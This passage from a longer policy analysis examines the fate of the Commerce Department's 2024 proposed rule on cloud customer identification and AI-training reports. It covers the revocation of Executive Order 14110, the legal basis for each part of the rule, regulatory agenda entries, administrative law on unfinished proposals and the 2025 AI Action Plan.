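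BIS was also very busy, sometimes issuing more than one rule a day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The firm's *Taking Stock*, a review of the administration's last months, lists new controls on quantum computers and chipmaking in September 2024, four rules on space technology in October (issued with the State Department), and a major package on memory chips and chipmaking equipment in December. BIS added 140 entities to its trade blacklist the same day it issued the December package. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule on worldwide chip exports, along with rules for chip manufacturers and laboratory equipment.

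Most of these were export controls, which other BIS staff may have written. The connected-vehicle rule is better evidence. BIS finished it in January 2025, using federal powers over foreign technology in American supply chains to restrict Chinese and Russian hardware and software in cars that connect to outside networks. BIS had a new office for this supply-chain work, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, and Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* names that office as the source of the cloud proposal.

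BIS used the same powers for two other projects that winter. In December 2024 it completed its general procedures for reviewing risky technology deals, almost four years after publishing them as an interim rule on 19 January 2021, the day Trump signed the cloud order. In early January it asked for comments on possible restrictions on Chinese and Russian drones. The cloud rule was probably competing with other work for the same people's time, but the link to the delay is an inference, since nobody at Commerce is known to have confirmed it. The bureau could finish complicated rules, which suggests that the cloud rule was a lower priority.

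The November 2024 election is the weakest of the usual explanations. It could explain why nobody made a last effort in December or January, but not why Commerce had no final rule by October. A change of president did put the AI-training reports at risk, because they came from Biden's own order, and the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress overturn rules finished late in the previous one. But other BIS rules faced the same risk, and the bureau hurried to issue them before Biden left. The customer identification section should have been safer than most, since it carried out an order Trump had signed.

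It is unclear whether Commerce sent a final version to OIRA for the second White House review. In early 2025, ArentFox Schiff still described the cloud rule as a proposal and mentioned no such draft. This is only weak evidence that none was sent, because a summary of published rules might not include a draft under review. OIRA's records for RIN 0694-AJ35 should settle the question. If they show a final draft, Commerce had finished most of the work and the rule stalled at the White House or was withdrawn from review. If they don't, the delay was inside Commerce, which would fit better with unfinished drafting and more urgent work elsewhere in the bureau.

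## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and what it removed

The cloud rule was still only a proposal when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's AI order, which contained the instructions behind two of the proposal's four parts, the AI-training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The reports lost their basis. It is less clear whether the reseller duties did, because Biden's order overlapped with Trump's 2021 order on resellers. The customer identification section and the special measures kept their basis in the 2021 order.

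### What Biden told Commerce to do about cloud companies

Subsections (c), (d) and (e) of section 4.2 covered cloud providers. In subsection (c), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose reporting rules (Federal Register, 2023). A US provider would have to report any foreign person who used its servers to train a large model with "potential capabilities" useful for cyberattacks. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The provider would also have to bar foreign resellers from selling its services unless they gave it the same information to pass on to the Secretary.

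Biden left it to the Secretary to decide which models counted, but he set an interim test. A model met the test if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because clusters don't reach their theoretical maximum.

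Both conditions had to hold, so a customer who trained the same model on a cluster half as fast would not have met the interim test, however long the run took. But the test never required cloud providers to report anything, because the reporting duty would have come from a final rule.

In subsection (d), Biden in effect extended Trump's 2021 scheme for US providers to their foreign resellers. He gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules making US providers ensure that these resellers "verify the identity of any foreign person that obtains an IaaS account". He wanted resellers to keep nearly the same records Trump had listed for US providers, but without the national identification number.

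Subsection (e) let the Secretary of Commerce use the President's IEEPA powers to carry out subsections (c) and (d). The AI-training reports depended heavily on this clause because Congress gave those powers to the President, not to Commerce.

### Three presidential acts in four days

Trump revoked the AI order through Executive Order 14148, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 28 January. The AI order was one of 78 actions from Biden's term that he revoked at once. Trump had signed the 2021 cloud order the day before that term began, so its absence from the list is weak evidence of his view of it. His letter to Congress of 17 March, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), is better evidence, because in it he reported the AI order's revocation and added that the 2015 cyber emergency "remains in effect".

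The revocation had little direct effect on the text of the cloud proposal. The proposal's duties were not in force, and Trump did not tell Commerce to withdraw it. Commerce had already proposed rules as Biden instructed, but it lost the power in subsection (e), which it would have needed to make the AI parts binding. Trump also told the directors of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

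Trump imposed a regulatory freeze the same day. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025) barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule until an agency head he had appointed or designated approved it. Agencies also had to withdraw rules they had sent to the Federal Register but not yet published, and to consider a 60-day delay for published rules not yet in effect. The definition of "rule" included notices of proposed rulemaking.

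Most of this did not affect the cloud proposal, which the Federal Register had published a year earlier and had no effective date to postpone. In *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration's Regulatory Freeze*, a note from the law firm Wiley, Baxenberg, Capeloto and colleagues (2025) thought agencies might also extend open comment periods, but the cloud proposal's had closed in April 2024.

The approval requirement meant that Commerce could not issue a final cloud rule, even one limited to Trump's own order, until one of his appointees agreed to it. This was a modest obstacle once the appointees were in place, so the freeze can't explain a long delay. Baxenberg and colleagues expected some pending proposals to go ahead because the law or order behind them was still in force. One of their examples was a contracting rule on sensitive government information, which was based on an order by President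 Obama. The same reasoning would apply to the customer identification section.

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In section 5 he told his advisers on science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security to review every action taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that might conflict with his policy of American dominance in AI. Agency heads would then "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions where appropriate, or propose to do so.

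This review covered the AI parts of the cloud proposal. They weren't regulations yet, but the review also included "other actions", and Commerce had written them on Biden's instructions. It is less clear that they conflicted with the new policy. CSET's researchers had warned that requiring reports on AI training could push foreign developers toward foreign clouds, which would be a reason to drop the requirement. But Trump listed national security among the aims of AI dominance, and the reports were meant to identify foreign customers training models for cyberattacks.

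The three advisers and two policy directors do not appear to have published the results of their reviews. Trump did not require them to, and he set no date for finishing the section 5 review. He did give the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use of AI. Two days after the revocation, Pozza, Scott and Lerman (2025) wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* that the fate of many projects begun under the AI order was uncertain. Without published results, nobody outside the government can tell whether the reviewers considered the cloud proposal.

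### Which order supports each part now

| Part of the 2024 proposal | Basis in the 2021 order | Basis in the revoked AI order | Support since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification (7.302) | Section 1 | None needed | Intact |
| Foreign resellers (7.303) | Arguable, from wording in sections 1 and 2 | Section 4.2(d) | Weakened |
| Special measures (7.307) | Section 2 | None needed | Intact |
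| AI-training reports (7.308) | At most the general power in section 7(a) | Section 4.2(c) | No specific basis |

The customer identification section clearly keeps its legal basis after the revocation. Trump told the Department of Commerce in a 2021 order to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, and Commerce relied on that instruction in 2024. US resellers also stay covered, because Commerce read the 2021 order's definition of a US provider as including them. The legal basis for the special measures is equally secure.

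The proposed identity checks by foreign resellers are the difficult case. Commerce said in 2024 that it was proposing them to implement section 4.2(d) of the AI order, which has been revoked. To keep them, Commerce would have to find enough support in the 2021 order.

Trump's Executive Order 13984 provides some basis for checking resellers' customers. Section 1 required procedures to verify "any foreign person acting as a lessee or sub-lessee" of US cloud services. A foreign company that rents a server from a foreign reseller of Amazon's services could reasonably count as a sub-lessee. Commerce also proposed to treat resale accounts as cloud products in their own right, which makes it easier to argue that the reseller's customer is using a US service. In its statement of the rule's purpose, which AGORA reproduces, Commerce cited both this order and Executive Order 14110 for the checks by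 providers and their resellers, without specifying which order supported which checks.

There are also serious reasons to doubt that the 2021 order covered foreign resellers. Trump directed section 1 at US providers and the accounts that foreigners obtain, and he didn't mention making foreign companies run their own identification programs. Commerce used the sub-lessee wording to justify covering US resellers, not foreign ones. If the 2021 order had already covered foreign resellers, Biden would have had less reason to write subsection (d), though presidents sometimes repeat existing powers to direct an agency's attention to them.

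Section 2 of the 2021 order lets the Secretary restrict "a Reseller Account", according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website on customs law, so Trump clearly had resellers in mind. But the Secretary must first make a finding about the foreign person or jurisdiction and consult other departments. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to drop a noncompliant reseller without such a finding. It is hard to derive an automatic cutoff from an order in which the President set out a slower procedure for much the same purpose.

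The reseller section is therefore best split in two. Commerce has a reasonable case for requiring identity checks on customers who rent US servers through a foreign reseller, but a weaker one for the supervision built around those checks. *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that providers would even have had to certify their resellers' programs to Commerce every year. It also notes that an account opened by an American could count as a foreign reseller account if a foreign person benefited from it.

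Commerce could drop the reseller section and act against individual resellers through special measures. That would be legally safer, but a hacker could avoid the identity check by renting from a foreign reseller, and the Secretary could respond only after a pattern of abuse had appeared.

### What the drafting history adds

Commerce didn't need the AI order to write a cloud rule, since its draft reached OIRA 75 days before Biden signed the order. OIRA cleared the proposal 81 days after the signing, so slightly more than half of the review came after Commerce received its new instructions.

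The AI order probably determined when the proposal came out. Biden's 90-day deadline for the AI-training reports ended on Sunday 28 January 2024, and Commerce published the proposal the next day. Commerce had already missed the 2021 order's deadline and the White House's September 2023 target. The revocation therefore also removed the most recent source of deadline pressure on Commerce, although Biden had set no deadline for a final rule.

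The Fall 2023 agenda entry, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News, describes a rule to implement only the 2021 order. Commerce may have written the entry before Biden signed the AI order and not updated it. If so, the entry is good evidence of what Commerce had sent to OIRA in August, but not of what it was planning by the end of the year.

The entry also describes Trump's 2021 order as requiring "certain providers and resellers" to verify their foreign customers. If Commerce meant foreign resellers, it already believed before the AI order that the 2021 order covered them. But it may have meant only US resellers, which it later classed as providers. Commerce does not appear to have published the August draft, which would settle the question.

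### Did the whole rule fall with the AI order?

Revoking the AI order did not end the whole proposed rule. Only parts of the proposal depended on that order, the revocation cancelled orders but not proposals, and Commerce could separate the AI parts from the rest.

The proposed rule depends only partly on Executive Order 14110, as the table shows. It also rests on the 2021 order, and Commerce gave it the same title as that order. Revoking an order doesn't cancel a proposal made under it. The agency has to withdraw the proposal, and Commerce isn't known to have done so.

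Commerce could also separate the parts, but it would have to do more than delete section 7.308, because it had borrowed several definitions from the AI order, including "AI model", "dual-use foundation model" and "foreign reseller". A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a broadly trained and widely usable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the potential to seriously threaten security or public health. Commerce could delete the AI definitions along with the reports. If it kept the reseller section, it would need its own definition of a foreign reseller, but it had already written one out in the proposal. These changes would take a lawyer little time and would not justify starting the rule over.

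The revocation did not remove the identity checks by US providers or the special measures. It is doubtful that the reseller section survived whole. The AI-training reports were removed only if they had no other legal basis.

### Could Commerce rebuild the AI-training reports on IEEPA?

The case for restoring the cloud clauses has some legal support. The cyber emergency is still in force, and IEEPA lets the President require records and reports about the foreign transactions it covers. Biden told Congress in the letter accompanying the AI order that he had relied on that statute for the cloud clauses. Commerce had also left the AI order out of its formal list of authorities, so the legal citation for the AI-training reports formally survived the revocation.

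Commerce may no longer be able to use the President's power under IEEPA to require reports on foreign customers who train AI models. Section 7(a) of the 2021 order lets it use that power only as needed to carry out the order's purposes, which are to identify foreign customers, keep records of their dealings and shut out hackers. Commerce could argue that a foreign hacker who trains an attack model on rented servers is the kind of customer Trump was worried about. But the proposed reports would have covered any foreign customer training a sufficiently capable model, including a bank or a university with no connection to hacking.

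Biden's wording also counts against Commerce. He began subsection (c) by finding that "additional steps must be taken", and told Congress that (c) and (d) imposed "additional record-keeping and reporting requirements". If the requirements were additional, the 2021 order probably hadn't already authorized them. Biden also gave Commerce separate IEEPA power to carry them out, which it would hardly have needed if section 7(a) were enough.

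The President could restore the AI-training reports with a short new order under the existing emergency. Commerce would take a considerable legal risk if it tried to restore them without one. A narrower requirement, such as reports only on customers whom a provider already suspects of hacking, might be safer, but the government would learn much less about foreign AI training.

### When a narrower rule would need a new proposal

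An agency can change a proposed rule before making it final, because otherwise public comments would be pointless. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which roughly means that people following the rulemaking could have expected the change and had a fair chance to comment on it. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the US Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule on home-care workers that reversed a position in the department's proposal, reasoning that people could have foreseen that the department might abandon it.

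Commerce could therefore very probably drop the AI-training reports and finalize the customer identification section without proposing it again. The reports had their own section, and several commenters had asked Commerce to deal with AI separately. Dropping the foreign reseller section would be similar. Commerce could probably also exempt customers from allied countries, as the Chamber of Commerce had suggested, though it would have to explain how the exemption fits with hackers' use of false identities.

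Adding requirements is riskier than removing them. If Commerce dropped the AI-training reports but made providers report every foreign customer who rented more than a certain number of chips, companies would have had no chance to comment on that number or on the new purpose, even if the rule were shorter than the 2024 proposal. The same problem would arise if Commerce brought back national identification numbers, which it told the public in 2024 it was leaving out. Commerce would also need another comment period if it relied heavily on new cost data that nobody outside the government had seen.

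A change in the legal basis falls between these cases. If Commerce kept the foreign reseller section but defended it entirely under the 2021 order, the public would already have seen the duties, but part of the legal argument for them would be new. Commerce cited that order in 2024, so a court might well find the notice sufficient. A new proposal, or at least a short reopening of comments, would still be safer.

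The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules involving military or foreign affairs functions from these notice requirements, and Commerce might try to use that exemption. Doing so would be awkward because Trump's 2021 order required Commerce to propose the rules for notice and comment.

### The separate proposal on AI developers

Another BIS proposal under the same AI order is a useful comparison. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, proposed that American AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters report to BIS every quarter. A company would have to notify BIS if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions about topics such as safety tests and protection against theft, and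 the company would have 30 days to answer. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024.

That proposal implemented section 4.2(a) of the AI order, but BIS based it on the Defense Production Act, not on IEEPA. The 1950 act lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defense, so BIS did not need a foreign customer or a declared emergency to use it. Executive Order 13603, an older order that Trump did not revoke in January 2025, had delegated this power to Commerce. The revocation of the AI order therefore removed the instruction to collect developers' reports but left BIS the delegated power to do so, while for the cloud reports it removed both the instruction and the delegated power.

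Biden also told Commerce to require reports from AI developers within 90 days, but only to propose regulations for cloud providers. BIS could collect the developers' information without a new rule, and it sent them a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline and more than seven months before it proposed the quarterly reports.

The developer proposal was still on the government's regulatory agenda more than seven months after Trump revoked the AI order. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists it among BIS's rules at the final stage in the agenda released in September 2025. Agencies often leave old entries on their agendas, so its listing is weak evidence that BIS intended to finish it.

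BIS is not known to have issued a final version of its proposed reporting rule for American AI developers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists Commerce's active, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules but does not include the proposal. The firm covers only rules that affect international trade, which may be why the proposal is missing.

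## The regulatory agendas and the legal status of an unfinished proposal

The Unified Agenda, the government's published list of rules in preparation, is the best public record of whether Commerce still planned to finish the cloud rule. In both 2024 editions, Commerce listed a final rule as its next step. By September 2025 the trade press no longer listed the rule among active BIS rules, and no later entry is known. The proposal's legal status did not change, because proposed rules do not expire. Commerce could still finish this one, though it would be wise to ask for comments again first.

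### How to read the Agenda

Federal agencies write the entries, and the Regulatory Information Service Center compiles them for OIRA. According to the center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), 78 agencies take part, and each entry belongs to one of five stages, three of which are active (prerule, proposed rule and final rule). An agency puts a rule in the final rule stage if it plans to publish a final or interim final rule as its next step, so the stage doesn't show how much of the work the agency has done.

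The other two stages are long-term actions and completed actions. A rule is a long-term action if the agency is still working on it but expects to publish nothing for at least 12 months. Completed actions are rules that the agency has finished or withdrawn since the previous edition, so a withdrawn rule should appear there only once. The online Agenda has a separate search for these two stages, so someone who looks only at the active list could wrongly conclude that Commerce had abandoned a rule it had postponed.

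Target dates in the regulatory agendas are not binding. Agencies may miss them, withdraw rules they have listed, or issue rules they never listed. For example, BIS has repeatedly delayed its plan to simplify an export license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. *Enforcement, Tariff Exclusions Among New Rules on DOC Docket*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the fall 2023 edition, gives January 2024 as the target for a proposed rule. The target was July 2024 in the spring 2024 edition and August 2025 in the spring 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, BIS still expected to issue the proposal within a year.

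An entry can disappear because the agency withdrew the rule, made it a long-term action, or merged it with another, as Commerce did with a rule on electronic export filings in the 2026 edition. The agency may also have decided that it did not need to list the rule, because Executive Order 12866 does not require agencies to include rules on military or foreign affairs functions. BIS lists many export controls anyway, but it could leave out a rule based on a national emergency.

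### The cloud rule's entries from 2021 to 2026

Agencies are supposed to keep one Regulation Identifier Number throughout a rulemaking, according to the government's *RID Form Instructions Fall 2025* (2025). But the cloud rule's number changed from 0605-AA61 to 0694-AJ35 after the rule's team moved to BIS, so a search under only one number would miss part of the history.

| Edition | Stage | Target date | Entry |
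|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Not established | Not established | No entry in the printed edition; online entry not found |
| Fall 2021 | Not established | Not established | No entry in the printed edition; online entry not found |
| Spring 2022, fall 2022 and spring 2023 | Not established | Not established | Not found |
| Fall 2023 | Not established, but Commerce's next step was a proposed rule | Not established | A rule to carry out sections 1, 2 and 5 of the 2021 order |
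| Spring 2024 | Final rule | December 2024 | A final rule on malicious use of US cloud services |
| Fall 2024 | Final rule | Not established | Listed under the proposal's full title |
| Spring 2025 | Apparently no longer active | None found | Not found; may be among long-term or completed actions |
| 2026 | Not established | None found | Not found in a law firm's summary; full online list not established |

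The cloud rule's absence from the two printed 2021 agendas means little, because the full list was online and the printed editions contain only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses and rules due for periodic review. The Department of Commerce's *Spring 2021 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2021) includes number 0605-AA60, a licensing plan for foreign technology deals, but not the cloud rule's 0605-AA61. The department's *Fall 2021 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2022) doesn't include it either, although the advance notice had come out by then.

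Chemical Facility Security News quoted the rule's entry in the fall 2023 agenda, so Commerce had listed it. The summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which selects rules that affect international trade, omits it. The firm's summaries can therefore omit the cloud rule even when Commerce has listed it.

The following spring, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket* did list a final rule to reduce the risks from hackers' misuse of American cloud services, with a target date of December 2024. Commerce therefore planned to finish about eight months after comments closed, before President Biden left office. That was ambitious, given how long Commerce had taken to issue the proposal.

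Commerce still listed the rule at the end of 2024. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (Export Compliance Daily, 30 December 2024) lists it in the final rule stage under the proposal's formal title. That title mentions a national emergency and "malicious cyber-enabled activities" but not the words "cloud" or "customer", so a keyword search could easily miss it.

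Such a search would instead turn up a different rule, on cloud services supplied by companies linked to foreign adversaries. BIS planned it under its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains. It would restrict risky foreign services used in the United States, whereas the 2024 proposal concerned foreigners using American services. In spring 2025, BIS still listed the foreign-adversary rule as active, with a target of September 2025.

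The customer identification rule is not on Export Compliance Daily's long list of BIS's proposed and final rules from the spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which came out in September 2025. The outlet had included the rule nine months earlier, so BIS had probably removed it from the agenda's active stages.

The revocation of the AI order doesn't fully explain this change, because BIS kept its proposal on reports from AI developers in the final rule stage even though that proposal carried out only the revoked order. The cloud rule disappeared although Trump's 2021 order still supported it. BIS may have reviewed the two proposals separately, or it may not have updated the entry for the reporting proposal.

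BIS could have moved the cloud rule to the long-term actions list or withdrawn it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the spring 2025 edition of the regulatory agenda covers upcoming, completed and withdrawn rules, but does not list the cloud rule under any of them. That slightly favors the long-term list, which the summary did not cover. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, the firm's summary of the 2026 edition, does cover long-term actions, but it does not list the cloud rule either. Given what the firm left out in 2023, neither omission settles whether the rule was withdrawn, but the spring 2025 agenda entry for RIN 0694-AJ35 should, if there is one.

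The government did not publish a fall 2025 edition. It posted the next one, the 2026 Agenda, on 3 July 2026 and printed part of it in the Federal Register on 14 August, according to *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a notice from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers actions the department expected to take between 1 November 2025 and 31 October 2026. Eight months of that period had passed when the list appeared, and the period has since ended, so even an active entry for the cloud rule would now be a poor guide to Commerce's plans.

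### Why the rule's absence from Commerce's priorities proves little

Along with the 2026 Agenda came the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which describes the rules the department considers most important. It names three from BIS:

- an interim final rule on AI export controls (RIN 0694-AJ90), which would formally rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and replace it with a simpler framework;
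- a process for adding copper products to the tariffs on copper (RIN 0694-AK36);
- looser export controls on drones going to certain partners and allies (RIN 0694-AJ72).

Commerce described only seven rules for the whole department, and the cloud rule is not among them. But the department's fisheries and oceans agency alone planned several hundred actions that year, so most rules in the full Agenda would not appear in a list that short.

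In its fall 2024 statement, the Department of Commerce named four BIS rules, on connected vehicles, machines that make peptides, foreign military and intelligence users, and human rights abuses by foreign security forces. It did not name the cloud rule, even though BIS listed it in the final rule stage in the same edition of the agenda. The Biden administration evidently didn't count it among BIS's most important rules either, which fits the view that it had a low priority before Trump took office.

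By the spring 2025 edition of the agenda, BIS had finished only some of its priority rules. It had completed those on vehicles and peptide machines, but the military rule was still pending and the one on foreign security forces was no longer on the active list.

The 2026 statement is also an unreliable guide to timing. It presents the copper process as an upcoming action for the year, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg found a copper rule of the same description among the long-term actions, which BIS did not expect to issue within 12 months. The firm lists as complete a rule easing controls on civil drones, apparently the same one the statement names as a priority. Commerce also seems to have reused old text. The statement cites Executive Order 14094, Biden's order on regulatory review, which Trump had revoked in January 2025, in a sentence that also appears in the 2024 version.

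The statement shows that Commerce was not publicly promising a cloud rule in 2026, but not that it had decided to drop one.

### Whether a proposed rule expires

The Administrative Procedure Act sets no deadline for finalizing a proposed rule. A proposal doesn't lapse when a president leaves office, when an executive order behind it is revoked, or when an agency removes it from the Agenda. Congress sometimes sets deadlines for particular rules, but neither IEEPA nor the 2021 order sets one for a final cloud rule.

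An agency normally withdraws a proposal by publishing a notice in the Federal Register giving its reasons, and it doesn't usually need to ask for comments first. Agencies also mark some proposals as withdrawn in the Agenda without publishing a notice, which leaves the public less certain about their status. If BIS did this with the cloud rule, it could still change its mind, but companies would have a stronger argument that they had stopped expecting a final rule.

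Courts can review some withdrawals. In 1989 the Mine Safety and Health Administration proposed new limits on harmful substances in mine air. It withdrew the proposal in 2002, partly because its priorities had changed, and the United Mine Workers sued. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2004 that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The agency still had to give good reasons for the withdrawal, even after thirteen years of inaction.

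BIS could probably meet that standard fairly easily. It could cite the advisory committee's doubts about identity checks, the disputed costs and the revocation of the AI order. A court would also probably defer more to BIS on national security than to an agency that Congress had told to protect miners' health.

### Finishing the rule on an old record

Agencies do revive old proposals. In July 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that listed companies recover executbonuses calculated from faulty accounts. It reopened comments in October 2021 and again in June 2022, then adopted the rule in October 2022, more than seven years after proposing it. Unlike Commerce, the commission had a duty to finish its rule, because Congress had ordered it in 2010. But the case shows how an agency can reopen comments on an old proposal instead of starting over.

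An agency that finalizes an old proposal can err by relying on new evidence without letting the public comment on it. The US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed protecting the Bruneau hot springs snail in 1985 and issued the final rule in 1993, long after the deadline Congress had set. In *Idaho Farm Bureau Federation v. Babbitt* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the service could still act after missing the deadline, but that it should have let the public comment on a government groundwater study it relied on in the final rule. The court left the snail's protection in place while the service corrected the error.

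Sometimes the agency itself decides that a proposal is too old to finalize. In 2008 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau withdrew a 2003 proposal that would have required investment advisers to have anti-money-laundering programs. After so much time, it did not want to proceed without publishing a new proposal and taking new comments. It proposed similar rules in 2015 and 2024 and issued a final version in August 2024.

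Comments on the cloud proposal are now a little over two and a half years old, which is not long by these standards. In *Mobil Oil v. EPA* (1994), the appeals court in Washington suggested that an agency reissuing a rule might not need another round of comments if the original record was still fresh. Much of the cloud record probably is still fresh, because hackers still use false identities and nobody has found an easy way to tell foreign customers from Americans at sign-up.

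The cost estimates are a weaker part of the record because commenters disputed them and the cloud market has changed since 2024. Commerce would probably need new figures, and if it relied heavily on them, it would have to open another comment period.

Commerce's safest course would therefore be to publish a short notice that explains the current legal basis, includes new cost data and invites comments for a month or two. It could then issue a final rule if the changes were modest. A new proposal would make more sense if Commerce wanted to add duties. Either route would take months, but much less time than the proposal has already been pending.

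### Whether anyone can sue over the delay

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. Anyone suing over the cloud rule would need to identify a legal duty to finish it.

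Commerce does not seem to have a legal duty to finish the rule. IEEPA gives the President powers but does not require him to regulate cloud companies, and the 2021 order told Commerce only to propose rules. The order also rules out private enforcement. For these reasons, a suit over the delay would very probably fail, even if the court considered the nearly six years since the order a long time.

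Suits of this kind succeed when an agency has a clearer duty. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to a petition for stricter standards on lead in paint and household dust, but eight years later it had not proposed them. In December 2017 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to propose a rule within 90 days and finish it within a year after that. The court found that Congress had given the agency a continuing duty to act on lead hazards.

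A cloud company or a security group could petition Commerce to finish or withdraw the rule. Agencies generally have to answer such petitions, and courts can review a refusal, though they rarely overturn one. Commerce might argue that the military and foreign affairs exception also frees it from the petition requirement. Even so, a petition might finally produce a public explanation.

### The ten-for-one order and national security rules

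President Trump's deregulation order, Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for every new one, and to keep the cost of its new rules within a budget. These requirements could be a serious obstacle to a potentially expensive cloud rule, but whether they apply depends on the order's definitions.

Section 5 of the order removes much of that obstacle. Its definition of a regulation excludes rules issued with respect to military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions. The director of the White House budget office can also exempt other categories. The exemption depends on what a rule does, so a BIS rule would not qualify just because BIS handles export controls.

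There is a strong case that the exemption covers the customer identification section. The section would carry out an order about foreign cyberattacks, under a declared national emergency, and its main purpose is to help investigators find the attackers. The White House could object that the rule would mostly regulate American companies' ordinary dealings with harmless customers, but that objection seems weak because many security rules work by placing duties on businesses. If the section were exempt, Commerce could skip the ten repeals but would still have to seek the public comments that the 2021 order requires.

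If the White House refused the exemption, Commerce could probably find ten rules to repeal. Its fisheries and oceans agency reported five deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025 and expected to finish about 14 more in 2026, though Commerce might need some of those to offset other rules. Offsetting the cloud rule's cost would be harder, because Commerce's low and high estimates were so far apart that it would need a much more precise figure to know how much to save elsewhere.

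## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and later White House documents

BIS apparently took the cloud rule off its active list between December 2024 and September 2025, and the agendas give no reason. During that period, on 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. The plan does not mention cloud customer identification, the 2021 order or the 2024 proposal, and neither does the cyber strategy of March 2026. Published accounts of the later AI orders and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence describe no duty to identify cloud customers.

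No explicit statement that Commerce would finish or withdraw the rule has come to light, though one would nearly settle the question. The notices renewing the cyber emergency come closest, but they concern the 2021 order, not the rule. A policy that fits or conflicts with the rule can suggest whether officials would welcome the rule, but not whether anyone is working on it. A document's omission of the rule is even weaker evidence, and matters only if the rule would have been an obvious thing to mention there.

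### Computing power in the AI Action Plan

The plan contains more than 100 recommendations to federal agencies and places no duties on companies. The passage closest to the cloud rule concerns export controls on AI chips. The White House wrote that denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing was a matter of national security. It asked Commerce and the President's science and security advisers to explore location verification features, which would let officials check that a chip is not in a country of concern. It also asked Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to find out where buyers are diverting chips. Commerce could then expand its checks on how foreign buyers use exported goods (end-use monitoring), especially in high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer.

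These measures apply to the hardware, so a chip in a Virginia data center would pass a location check even if a company in Shanghai were renting it. A rule on remote customers would fit the plan's broader stated goal of denying adversaries access to computing, but the plan doesn't recommend one.

The law firm Davis Polk wrote in its note on the plan's export and security recommendations that remotely accessible computing and cloud storage might raise the plan's security concerns because state-linked users could reach them secretly. It also warned providers that monitoring customers could be difficult. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, expected the administration to expand export controls to keep American computing from China and other adversaries (*America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Both firms expected action on export controls, which is not evidence that the Department of Commerce would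 return to the 2024 proposal. The department later titled one of its planned export rules "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls".

The full text of the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), explicitly mentions cloud service providers in only one recommendation. The White House wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with them for priority access to computing in a national emergency. That recommendation has nothing to do with checking customers.

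Two other recommendations would make American computing easier to buy. The White House wanted to develop spot and forward markets for computing, like those for commodities, because startups and universities often can't afford long contracts with the largest cloud companies. It also wanted to sell complete packages of American AI technology to allied countries, and Davis Polk reports that the packages could include cloud services.

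Resale of computing time and the export policy could both complicate identity checks. If traders can resell computing time, the original provider may know less about who finally uses it, as already happens with foreign resellers. The export policy reflects a concern similar to one the rule's critics raised in 2024, when they argued that extra checks would send foreign customers to foreign clouds. The White House warned that other countries would turn to America's rivals if America failed to meet foreign demand. But it also said that exports must meet US-approved security requirements, and Commerce could make identity checks one of them. The export policy therefore conflicts more with a costly rule than with customer checks themselves.

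### The review of rules that hinder AI

The plan's first recommendations aim to cut regulation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The Office of Management and Budget was to work with all agencies to revise or repeal rules, guidance and other documents that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".

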